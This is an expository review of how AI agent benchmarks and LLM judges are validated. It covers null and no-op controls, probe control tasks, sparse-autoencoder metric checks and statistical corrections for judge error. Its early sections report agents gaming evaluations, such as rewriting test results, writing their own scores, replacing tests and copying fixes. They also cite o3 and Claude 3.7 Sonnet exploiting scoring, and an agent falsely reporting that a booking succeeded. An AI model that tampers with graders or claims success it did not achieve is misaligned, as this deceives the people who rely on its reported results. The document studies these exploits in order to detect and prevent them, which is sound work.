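Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the cycle up to three times on the four benchmarks that responded well. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits in those two, but others may exist. These results also don't show whether the patched graders still accept correct work, which can be checked with an oracle solver.

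The paper also contains a checklist of 30 questions to answer before releasing a benchmark. One item is to run a null agent, which gives empty responses, on every task and treat any score above zero as a flaw. This rule seems right for customer service, since even a customer whose request is refused should get a reply. Another item is to include crashed runs in the average.

The checklist doesn't call for a random agent or one that always gives the same answer. This gap is significant because a null agent wouldn't expose one of the flaws BenchJack found in WebArena. Many WebArena tasks accept any reply that contains the right short answer, so a fixed reply listing the numbers from 0 to 999, "yes", "no" and a few other words passes many of them.

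### Trivial outputs and tampering

The exploits in these two studies are of very different kinds.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Kind of exploit |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Returns at once | Trivial output |
| τ-bench | Outputs all the data | Trivial output |
| WebArena | Gives an empty reply to an unanswerable question | Trivial output |
| WebArena | Sends the same list of numbers and words every time | Trivial output |
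| NetArena | Copies answers from the benchmark's public files | Leaked answers |
| SWE-bench Verified | Adds a file that changes every test result to "passed" | Tampering |
| SWE-Lancer | Replaces the tests with one that always passes | Tampering |
| FrontierSWE | Writes its own score into the results file | Tampering |
| AgentBench | Submits an answer that the grader runs as code | Tampering |

If a trivial output scores well, a high score doesn't require the ability under test. An agent that gives up, crashes or misunderstands the request may produce such an output by accident, so this can inflate the scores of agents that aren't trying to cheat. Reading transcripts for signs of cheating won't reveal these cases, because the agent didn't cheat, so the developer has to change the tasks or the scoring.

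Tampering shows that the grader is insecure. A weak agent is very unlikely to accidentally write a file that rewrites test results, and an agent that writes one has shown some programming skill. A benchmark that is open to tampering can still give accurate scores for agents that don't tamper, so a score of 100% for BenchJack does not make every other score meaningless. The developer needs to isolate the grader and check the transcripts of agents with high scores.

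Most of the near-perfect scores in the BenchJack audit depended on tampering. On eight of the ten benchmarks, the main flaws let the agent influence the grader's code, environment or inputs. On the other two, MLE-bench and WebArena, the main flaws were leaked answers and weak scoring rules. None of the ten main exploits consisted of doing nothing, so the audit is strong evidence about security but provides little evidence of how much credit an idle agent would get on these benchmarks.

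Real models sometimes cheat. Wang, Li and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench but got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from the project's history. They also cite tests by METR, a research organisation, in which o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30% of runs. o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are old models, but their behaviour shows that tampering is more than a theoretical risk.

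### Judges that grade agents' work

Many newer agent benchmarks require agents to produce spreadsheets or presentations or to complete errands, and a judge grades the results against a rubric. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on 24 investment-banking tasks with 2,464 criteria. Two bankers assessed every criterion, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The agents had met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 66.3% of the time.

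Dücker and colleagues therefore used a measure on which that judge scores zero:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's "unmet" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of truly unmet criteria that the judge finds. A trivial judge that always answers "unmet" has an F1 of 0.504 on the banking tasks and 0.747 on OpenClaw, a second set of 396 criteria from tasks such as managing a calendar and contacting people. Agent-as-a-Judge running on GPT-5.4-Mini, one of the real judges in the study, also scored 0.747 on OpenClaw.

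The table shows how often each judge was wrong. Gandalf is the one that Dücker and colleagues built.

| Judge | What it can see | Errors, banking | Errors, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | The agent's files and tools | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| AutoRubric | Only the trajectory | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, through a fixed series of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |

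A trajectory is the record of an agent's messages and actions. AutoRubric, the framework from the Industrial Revolution example, can't open the spreadsheet it is grading, yet it did almost as well as Gandalf on the banking tasks. The trajectory records what the agent wrote into the file, which helps explain this result. Both had their highest error rates on visual presentation (17.0% for AutoRubric and 16.1% for Gandalf), so opening the file is not enough to judge its appearance reliably.

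These error rates count both unmet criteria that were credited and met criteria that were rejected. Together with the F1 scores, they imply that Gandalf credited about 13% of the unmet banking criteria. On OpenClaw, Archipelago credited only about 3% of the unmet criteria, but it also rejected about half of the criteria that the agents had met.

An agent is especially likely to get undeserved credit when it claims success it didn't achieve. In one τ-bench run, the booking system rejected a payment because the amounts didn't add up, but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. A judge with a general rubric passed the run with high confidence.

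*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricForge, a method that gives a model the runs a judge got wrong, along with the true results, and has it rewrite the rubric. The new rubric told the judge to look for evidence such as error messages and confirmed changes. The judge passed nine of 52 failed τ-bench runs with the general rubric and six with the new one. On WebShop, a shopping benchmark, the number fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failed runs.

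The evidence for the method is weak. With the new rubric, the judge wrongly passed six failed τ-bench runs instead of nine, a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as roughly half. With either rubric, it recognised only two of the ten successful runs. Overall accuracy was 77.4% with the new rubric and 72.6% with the general one, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and always answering "fail" would have been right 83.9% of the time. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, so stronger judges may well do better.

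The true results came from τ-bench's own database check, which counted a run as a success if the agent did nothing on a task it should have refused. Quinn and colleagues rewarded rubrics for matching these results, so their method could teach a judge to accept inaction.

### Runs that leave nothing to grade

Some agents finish without producing a file or an answer. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can work for a requested length of time, using tasks from 18 benchmarks. It gave a score of zero to the 56 of its 1,991 runs that left nothing to grade.

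Scoring empty runs as zero has a large effect on WildClawBench, a set of long agent tasks that accounts for 24 of the 56 empty runs. The average over its 84 runs is 49.2%, but it would have been 68.9% if Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had dropped the empty ones. Zero is the better choice because dropping empty runs would reward an agent for abandoning hard tasks. It can still be unfair, because in some of the 56 cases the agent may have produced output that was lost when the run ended.

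When missing output automatically scores zero, no judge grades it, so it also can't get vacuous credit. But the rule doesn't apply to an agent that returns its starting material unchanged. In PPTArena, agents edit PowerPoint presentations, and a judge gives up to five points for following the instructions and up to five for visual quality. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko add the two and divide by ten. If an agent saves a good-looking presentation without changing it, and the judge gives it no points for the instructions and four for quality, it scores 40%, not far below the 48.7% that Fable 5.1 averaged on these tasks.

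## How to build trivial baselines and paired no-op controls

Each trivial baseline tests only one shortcut, so developers need several controls. They also have to decide in advance what score each one should get.

### A graded set of controls

The table starts with a control that contains nothing and ends with two that should get full marks.

| Control | What it isolates | Score it should get | What a different score means |
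|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | Credit that needs no text | 0 | The rubric or formula rewards absence, or the judge credits missing content |
| Constant refusal | Credit for caution and politeness | 0 if the request is harmless | Caution counts as help |
| Generic on-topic text | Credit for subject and fluency | 0 on criteria that need specifics | The criteria are vague, or the judge accepts anything on the right topic |
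| Echo of the prompt | Credit for the user's own words | 0 on criteria that need new content | The judge confuses question and answer, or the criteria only need facts the user supplied |
| Good answer to a different prompt | Credit for good writing | Only the points for style and format | The judge rewards general quality |
| Answer written without the question | How far a writer can guess what earns points | About the same as generic text | The criteria are predictable |
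| Text stuffed with rubric terms | Keyword matching | 0 | The judge looks for words rather than claims |
| Truncated answer | Credit for content after the cut | Only the points for what precedes the cut | The judge fills in the rest |
| Do-nothing agent | Tasks that need no action | 0 | The starting state already counts as success |
| Reference answer | Whether the judge recognises good work | Full marks | The judge is too strict, or the rubric requires too much |
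| Oracle solver | Whether the tasks are possible | A pass on every task | A task is impossible, or the grader rejects correct work |

These scores hold only if the formula gives no points for avoided faults. It is safer to determine the correct verdict for each criterion by hand and compare the judge's verdicts with those.

The paracetamol rubric gives 5 points for a correct dose, 3 for the daily maximum and 2 for explaining when to see a doctor. A refusal such as "I can't give medical advice, please ask a doctor" should earn nothing, because it doesn't explain when to see one. A lenient judge might give it 0.2. The text "correct dose, daily maximum, when to see a doctor" should also earn nothing, although it contains most of the rubric's words.

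A good answer to a different prompt can deserve points. An answer about taking ibuprofen for a headache, for example, may correctly explain when a headache needs a doctor, which is worth 0.2. An answer about repairing a bicycle deserves nothing. The ibuprofen answer better tests whether the judge checks which drug an answer is about, while the bicycle answer better tests whether the judge rewards good writing on any subject.

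An echo of the question may also deserve points, especially if the question includes a long medical history. If a criterion is "mentions the patient's kidney disease", the judge would be right to give credit for copying. The criterion is at fault, and should require the answer to use that fact.

A developer can produce an answer without the question by giving a capable model everything else, such as the attached documents, the format instructions and the benchmark's general subject, and asking it to guess. This is the closest counterpart to the hypothesis-only classifier. If most health rubrics in a benchmark give points for advice to see a doctor, the model will probably give that advice and score well without seeing the question.

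### Positive controls

To catch a judge that is too strict, a developer also needs cases that deserve credit, including both short and long reference answers. It also helps to regrade each reference answer with one required fact removed, since the judge should then withdraw credit only for that fact.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) combines positive and negative controls in one design. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many simpler signals, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to something meaningful, but they don't know the right breakdown for a real model, so Chanin used artificial data built from 16,384 known features.

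His positive control was a perfect autoencoder made directly from the first 4,096 features. For negative controls, he took an ordinary autoencoder and randomised its weights, randomised them while keeping the usual number of active latents, or shuffled its output directions. He also included tasks about features that the autoencoders had no room to learn. A working benchmark should rank the perfect autoencoder first and the broken ones last.

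Chanin compared 35 autoencoders of known quality and found that SCR, a popular metric, gave higher scores to worse autoencoders at some settings. Negative controls alone might not have revealed this, because a metric can give low scores to random weights and still rank working systems in the wrong order.

### What a control has to share, and what it has to lack

Epidemiologists use outcomes that a treatment can't affect as controls. Suppose people who get a flu vaccine have fewer hospital stays for flu. The vaccine may work, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. A flu vaccine can't prevent broken bones, so researchers can also count hospital stays for fractures. If vaccinated people have fewer of those too, their better health probably explains part of the difference in flu stays.

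Lipsitch and colleagues popularised the term "negative control" for such checks in 2010. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates their two conditions: the control must lack the effect under study and share the suspected bias. Fractures meet both, because general health affects them and the vaccine doesn't. The number of letters in a patient's name lacks the effect but doesn't share the bias, so finding no difference there wouldn't help rule out the bias.

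The same conditions apply to a judge. Suppose a judge adds 0.2 to the score any fluent paragraph deserves. A real answer scores 0.7, of which 0.5 is for its content. The developer doesn't know this split and tries to find it by subtracting a control's score.

| Control | Shares the bias | Lacks the content | Score | Credit that seems to be for content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | No | Yes | 0 | 0.7 |
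| Vague paragraph of the same length | Yes | Yes | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The same paragraph with correct advice on when to see a doctor | Yes | No | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Only the vague paragraph works as a control. The empty string isn't fluent, so it can't show whether the judge rewards fluency. The last control contains some of the content it is supposed to lack, which makes the real answer look worse than it is.

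Bots and colleagues also cover cases where the suspected bias is measurement error, which is the closest parallel to a faulty judge. In these cases, the control must be subject to the same source of error. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide beforehand what result counts as null and how similar the control has to be, since few controls share every source of bias.

Even a well-chosen control can mislead. *Negative controls*, a 2023 paper on their limits, points out that a null result may come from two biases that cancel out. For example, a judge might add 0.2 for fluency and subtract 0.2 for vagueness. A fluent but vague paragraph would then score zero, although the judge still gives every fluent, specific answer 0.2 too much. Several controls with different weaknesses are more likely to reveal the problem.

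### Building matched pairs

The controls in the first table can be the same for every question. For paired no-op controls, the developer makes a separate one for each question, which allows much closer matching. The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the component to disable, such as the specific medical facts in an answer.
2. Make a second version that lacks this component but has the same length, format and register.
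3. Write down which criteria should change their verdict and which should not.
4. Grade both versions with the same judge, prompt and settings. Use separate calls in random order, and remove anything that identifies the control.
5. Compare the verdicts criterion by criterion.
6. Have people read a sample of pairs, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and check that the component is gone and that nothing else important has changed.

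For the paracetamol question, the real answer might be "Take 500 mg to 1 g every four to six hours, and no more than 4 g in 24 hours. See a doctor urgently if the headache is sudden and severe." Its no-op could be "Take the recommended amount at sensible intervals, and never exceed the limit for one day. See a doctor if anything about the headache seems to call for it." The two are about equally long and sound alike, but the no-op doesn't give a dose, a maximum or a specific reason to see a doctor, so it should fail all three criteria.

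Total scores can hide which criteria the judge credited. Suppose another chatbot's answer gives only the correct dose and scores 5/10. The judge rejects the no-op on the dose but credits it for the daily maximum and the advice about doctors, so the no-op also scores 5/10. Because the totals are equal, the judge seems unable to tell the two answers apart. The verdicts on each criterion show that it judged the dose correctly both times and gave the no-op vacuous credit on the other two.

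A developer can check the matching with a rule that sees only a surface feature, such as length. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives a bound for rules of this kind. Take any test of length, such as "over 200 words", and find the gap between the share of real answers that pass it and the share of no-ops that do. Write TV for the largest gap that any such test can produce. A rule that reads only length can then tell real answers from no-ops with an accuracy of at most

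(1 + TV) ÷ 2.

If 90% of the real answers and 30% of the no-ops have over 200 words, the total variation distance (TV) between their length distributions is at least 0.6, so a judge could tell them apart 80% of the time by looking only at length. If the two groups have the same distribution of lengths, TV is zero, and no rule based only on length can beat guessing.

Some real answers are too short to imitate with vague text. If the answer is "432", a better control is the answer to another question of the same type, such as "517", which has the right form but the wrong content.

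Real outputs and controls need identical grading settings because small choices can move scores a lot. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studied pipelines in which one model explains the latents of a sparse autoencoder and another grades the explanations. The text collection, the examples drawn from it, the model that writes the explanations and the method of paraphrasing them together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did. When only the text collection changed, agreement between the scores was between 0.02 and 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. A developer who graded the real outputs in March and the controls in June, with a new model version and new examples, could easily mistake the effect of those changes for an effect of content.

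People need to check the pairs because edits often fail to remove a fact completely, as the study of clinical notes showed. A no-op that still contains the fact is not a valid control, because a control must lack the effect.

### Three places for the no-op

The no-op can replace part of the output, part of the scenario or part of an intervention. Which one it should replace depends on the claim the developer wants to test.

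A no-op in the output tests whether credit depends on what the answer contains. The vague paracetamol answer and Fan and Yoon's deletion test are both examples. Only the text sent to the judge changes, so the system under test doesn't have to run again. For an agent, the no-op could be a run that opens the same files and ends with a normal closing message but changes nothing. This is a stricter test than using an agent that stops at once, because a judge given the record of the run will have plenty of activity to grade.

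A no-op in the scenario tests whether the system responds to the feature that should trigger a behaviour. Suppose a user says they took three times the daily maximum of paracetamol, and the judge checks whether the chatbot recommends urgent medical help. In the control, the user took a normal dose and the rest of the message is the same. A chatbot that recommends urgent help both times correctly gets credit for the overdose case, but that credit is no evidence that it noticed the overdose.

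Fan and Yoon construct such pairs for training. They change only one relevant fact in a prompt, such as an age from 40 to 60. Each version gets its own rubric, and a label on each criterion shows whether it stays the same or changes in what it requires, how much it counts, or whether it applies. These labels would be just as useful in an evaluation. A good system should satisfy the changed criteria in both versions, which it can do only by adapting its answer.

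A no-op in the intervention works like a placebo in a drug trial. Researchers sometimes try to change a model's behaviour by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to its internal activity. Any large enough addition may disturb the model, so they should compare the result with the effect of adding a random vector of the same magnitude in the same place. Suppose the model admits mistakes in 20% of cases without steering, 28% with random vectors and 45% with the steering vector. Then only 17 of the 25 points of increase depend on the vector's direction. A single random vector could have an unusual effect by chance, so it is better to use several.

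For fine-tuning, the sham is a second training run on the same number of examples, with the same length and format but content unrelated to the target behaviour. This content is hard to choose. If the target is honesty and the sham examples are careful, well-written answers to factual questions, they may also make the model more honest, and the comparison would then understate the effect of the real training.

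### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who study the internals of language models faced a similar problem some years ago. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of a text, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb, from a larger model's internal representation of that text. If the probe does well, the representation may contain grammatical information in a usable form, or the probe may have memorised each word's usual part of speech.

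Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a control for memorisation. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the real task's 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, with each tag coming up about as often as in the real task. Because the random tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can do well on them only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

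| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about the representation. Cutting it to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, did not consistently help.

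The control also changed the comparison between two layers of ELMo, the language model in the study. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from information about word identity rather than grammar.

This control has its own weakness because it assumes that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. A representation that clearly identifies each word also makes random tags easier to learn, so a high score on them may partly reflect the representation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, but another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

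Later work fits the control more closely to the suspected shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by recognising how early a state is. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which tests how well a probe can recognise position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that only position remains informative. All 50 main probes beat this shuffled control, so position alone can't explain their success. The average margin was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

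### Good explanations of networks that learned nothing

The precedent closest to model-graded evaluation is the scoring of explanations of sparse autoencoder latents. A language model reads texts in which a latent is active and writes a short explanation, such as "words about economic development". A judge then reads the explanation and texts with some words marked, and decides whether the marks fit the explanation. Researchers had taken high scores as a sign that the autoencoder had found concepts the network had learned.

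If so, a network that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted autoencoders to the trained models, copies with random weights, and the models before any training. Llama-3.1-70B wrote and graded explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder.

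For the largest model, the score curves of the trained and random networks overlapped, but another control scored close to chance. In that control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights and replaced the vector representing each word with new random numbers every time the word appeared.

Together, the two controls suggest that an autoencoder can find latents that respond to single words even in a random network, because the network still represents the same word in a consistent way. In an untrained network, one latent responded to "papers", and the explanation correctly named that word. The judge was right to give such explanations high marks, but those marks don't show that the network learned the concept. Inferring that it did is a failure of task validity rather than outcome validity.

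Heap and colleagues also matched their control to the trained model, drawing random weights with the same mean and variance as each of its weight matrices. On several measures, the randomized networks resembled the trained model more than the real untrained model did, possibly because training changes the size of the weights. With only the untrained model as a control, the metrics would have looked better at detecting learning than they are.

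The result covers only one family of models, and the gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models. Earlier work by Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores clearly separated trained from random networks with a single layer. Heap and colleagues also found that latents in trained models respond to a wider range of words, especially in later layers, and that some of these broader latents have good explanations. The usual average score doesn't show this. They don't conclude that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

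In a follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and disabled parts of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each latent is active, and its decoder holds the direction each latent stands for. In one version, the decoder's directions had to stay close to their random starting points. This version's explanations scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues regard this as a criticism of the metrics, not of autoencoders in general.

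This control is far from a no-op, so the comparison is less damaging than it looks. The explanation score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder was free to learn. The decoder could also learn a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but that still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in the same 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Freezing the encoder is a better control for this metric, and it did lower the scores. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder's directions at random values, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

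Other measures pass such tests more clearly. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) applied several metrics for image models to trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activity. The paper's own metrics gave much lower scores without training. Among the others, MS hardly changed, and CKNNA gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

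Chen asked whether a grader needs to read the explanation at all. In stored results for 500 latents of GPT-2 small, most of the texts that activated a latent had been cut to put the most active word in the centre. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre word is marked reached 97.9% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the language models that did the grading. The records don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. Under a less favourable assumption about their positions, the rule's accuracy falls to 88.0%, which is not clearly better than the models. A rule that only counts the marks doesn't depend on that assumption and reached 96.9%.

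There is little sign that the judges relied on the centre mark, since they rarely followed the centre rule on the few items (16 for each judge) where it gives the wrong answer. Chen then removed the position cue by cutting new texts at random points, and had a commercial model called Jev predict from each explanation how active the latent would be on every word. The predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activity when Jev was given the right explanations, and 0.013 when it was given explanations of other latents. These swapped explanations are a control, like good answers to a different prompt, and they scored close to zero, as they should. Chen recommends reporting every such score next to the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, measured on the same items.

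## How to read a score against its controls

Suppose a developer grades a system's answers to 200 items and also grades an empty string as the answer to each item. The system averages 0.62 and the empty string averages 0.30. The developer's assessment of the system depends on how they use the empty string's score.

### The paired difference

The simplest step is to subtract the empty string's score from the system's score on each item and average the 200 differences. Here the average is 0.32. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.40, the standard error is

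0.40 ÷ √200 = 0.028,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.38.

Subtracting the control's score item by item usually narrows the confidence interval, because a lenient rubric raises both scores and the subtraction removes the shared part. If each set of scores has a standard deviation of 0.35 and the developer treats the two sets as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is 0.035.

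The unit of analysis should be the item, even if each item has ten criteria. Verdicts on the same answer tend to be correlated, so 2,000 verdicts contain much less information than 2,000 independent observations. Rao and Callison-Burch found that five worked examples raised a judge's accuracy on the chemistry answers by 2.7 percentage points, but they reported the gain without a significance test because several decisions concerned the same student.

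The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch compared research reports from Gemini and OpenAI on 65 questions using a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores at random within questions and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one. Gemini's lead was significant with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). A developer who relies on a small difference should regrade both sets of outputs with another judge.

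### The rescaled score

A difference of 0.32 is hard to interpret without knowing how much a good answer would earn. If reference answers average 0.92 on the same items, the developer can place the system between the two controls. Write s for the system's score, s0 for the null output's and s1 for the positive control's:

(s − s0) ÷ (s1 − s0) = (0.62 − 0.30) ÷ (0.92 − 0.30) = 0.52.

The system gets about half of the credit that separates an empty string from a reference answer.

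Cohen's κ, the statistic for agreement between raters, has the same form:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters agree on 85% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.70. Without this correction, raw agreement overstates by tens of percentage points how well judges discriminate, according to *Reliability without Validity* (2026). *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that check agents' work, uses a rescaled accuracy for the same reason, so a program that rejects everything scores zero even though it is right about every bad output.

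The end points of a rescaled score are measurements that depend on the developer's choice of controls, whereas those of κ are perfect agreement and a chance level calculated from how often each rater uses each label. If an overly strict judge gave the reference answers only 0.75, the same system would have a rescaled score of 0.71. Readers therefore need the three original scores too. For a confidence interval, the developer can draw 200 items at random with replacement, recalculate all three averages, and repeat the process many times.

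Rescaling works badly when the controls are close together. If the floor is 0.70 and the reference answers score 0.80, a change of 0.02 in the system's score changes the rescaled score by 0.2.

### When the null output never scores

A judge that never gives an empty string credit in a set of trials may still have a true error rate above zero. An error rate of p produces no errors in n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. Thirty trials without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1%.

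The rule applies only to the kind of trial the developer ran. Grading one blank reply 300 times on one question reveals little about other questions. Zhao and colleagues found that a judge can reject every blank reply on one dataset and accept more than half on another.

Missing verdicts also make a control's score uncertain. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how judges react to rewording, reports that one judge declined to answer a quarter of the relevance items, while another declined none. If a judge rejects 150 of 200 blank replies and gives no verdict on the other 50, the share it would have credited could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. Counting the missing verdicts as rejections would give a score of 0% and hide that uncertainty.

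*JudgeSense* recommends reporting a trivial baseline's score on a benchmark, with an interval and the number of cases. Such a baseline can expose flaws like one that arose while *JudgeSense* was being built, when the prompt wording assigned to each item revealed the correct answer. A judge that always gave the same answer would then have seemed to prefer some wordings.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

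Null outputs measure one kind of judge error. To estimate how many outputs are really good, a developer needs two error rates for ordinary outputs. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The judge's pass rate combines them:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Rogan and Gladen solved this for the true rate in 1978, in work on medical screening tests:

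true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge passes 60% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the corrected rate is 0.40 ÷ 0.75, or 0.53. The formula applies only to yes-or-no verdicts, so for a rubric the developer would correct the share of criteria marked as met rather than the weighted score.

The error rates are estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for their uncertainty. Suppose the judge graded 1,000 outputs, and its error rates come from another 100 good and 100 bad outputs labelled by people. The method gives an interval of 0.46 to 0.60 for the corrected pass rate. The usual interval for the raw pass rate, 0.57 to 0.63, is narrower and doesn't contain the corrected estimate.

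But if people graded 200 randomly chosen outputs and the developer ignored the judge, the interval would be about equally wide, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts add almost nothing in this example. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for their correction to make better use of human labels than human grading alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even in the most favourable case. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

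The correction also needs enough labels of both kinds. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 pairs labelled similar and 91 of 94 labelled dissimilar, which is a reasonable basis for correcting its results on a larger set. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one film catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates on that catalogue fell below zero, and the paper kept the raw rates as its main result.

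A published false-positive rate is sometimes a share of all verdicts, but the formula needs the share of unmet criteria that the judge credited. Mahmoud and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 19.8% for GPT-4o-mini in science. This is a share of all verdicts, since it adds up to 100% with the false negatives (4.4%) and the agreements (75.8%). If half of the criteria were unmet, the judge credited about 40% of those, so its specificity was 0.60 rather than the 0.80 obtained by subtracting the published rate from 1.

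### Why null outputs flatter a judge

Null outputs make specificity easy to estimate because their correct verdict is known without labeling. But the estimate is likely to be too high for a capable system, since most of its bad outputs are plausible wrong answers, which are much harder to reject.

The clearest evidence comes from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026). Three judges read patches from 35 coding agents for the same 250 software bugs and decided whether each patch fixed the bug. The benchmark's tests provided the correct verdicts.

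| Judge | Empty patches accepted | Failed patches accepted (median across agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 271 | 65.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 271 | 66.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 of 271 | 40.0% |

Two of these judges accepted about two thirds of a typical agent's failed patches, even though 271 rejections in a row suggest a specificity of at least 98.9% by the rule of three.

Some of the failed patches may have been correct, since tests can be too strict. Li had GPT-5.5 review 175 failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, giving it the maintainers' fix for comparison. It disputed the test result for 41 of them. Adjusting for such disputes lowered the judges' average false-acceptance rates by only two to four percentage points, so faulty tests probably explain little of the gap.

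A pass rate corrected with the wrong specificity can be less accurate than the uncorrected rate. The table uses the same observed pass rate (0.60) and sensitivity (0.95) as before.

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00, as measured on blank replies | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 0.60, GPT-6 Sol's median on failed patches | 0.36 |

The correction raises the score instead of lowering it when it uses the figure from blank replies. If the specificity were 0.34, the corrected rate would be negative. A judge that lenient would pass 66% of outputs even if all were bad, so it is unlikely to have passed only 60%.

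A judge's specificity also depends on how the system it grades fails. Suppose a judge rejects every blank reply and 60% of plausible wrong answers. Its specificity is 0.80 if half of the system's failures are blank and the rest are plausible wrong answers, but 0.64 if only 10% are blank.

Other studies found similar results. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested 14 models as judges of feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. These models are now old, but *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which includes Claude Sonnet 5, found that judges using the basic prompt were right on 96.6% of all items and only 61.8% of the ambiguous ones, where most of their errors were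 too lenient.

### What each correction assumes

Rogan and Gladen's formula can use labels from another system's outputs if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on those outputs. Prediction-powered inference instead measures how far the judge is off on average. If people pass 108 of 200 randomly chosen outputs and the judge passes 122, the judge's pass rate is 0.07 too high. Subtracting this from its pass rate of 0.60 on the remaining outputs gives a corrected rate of 0.53.

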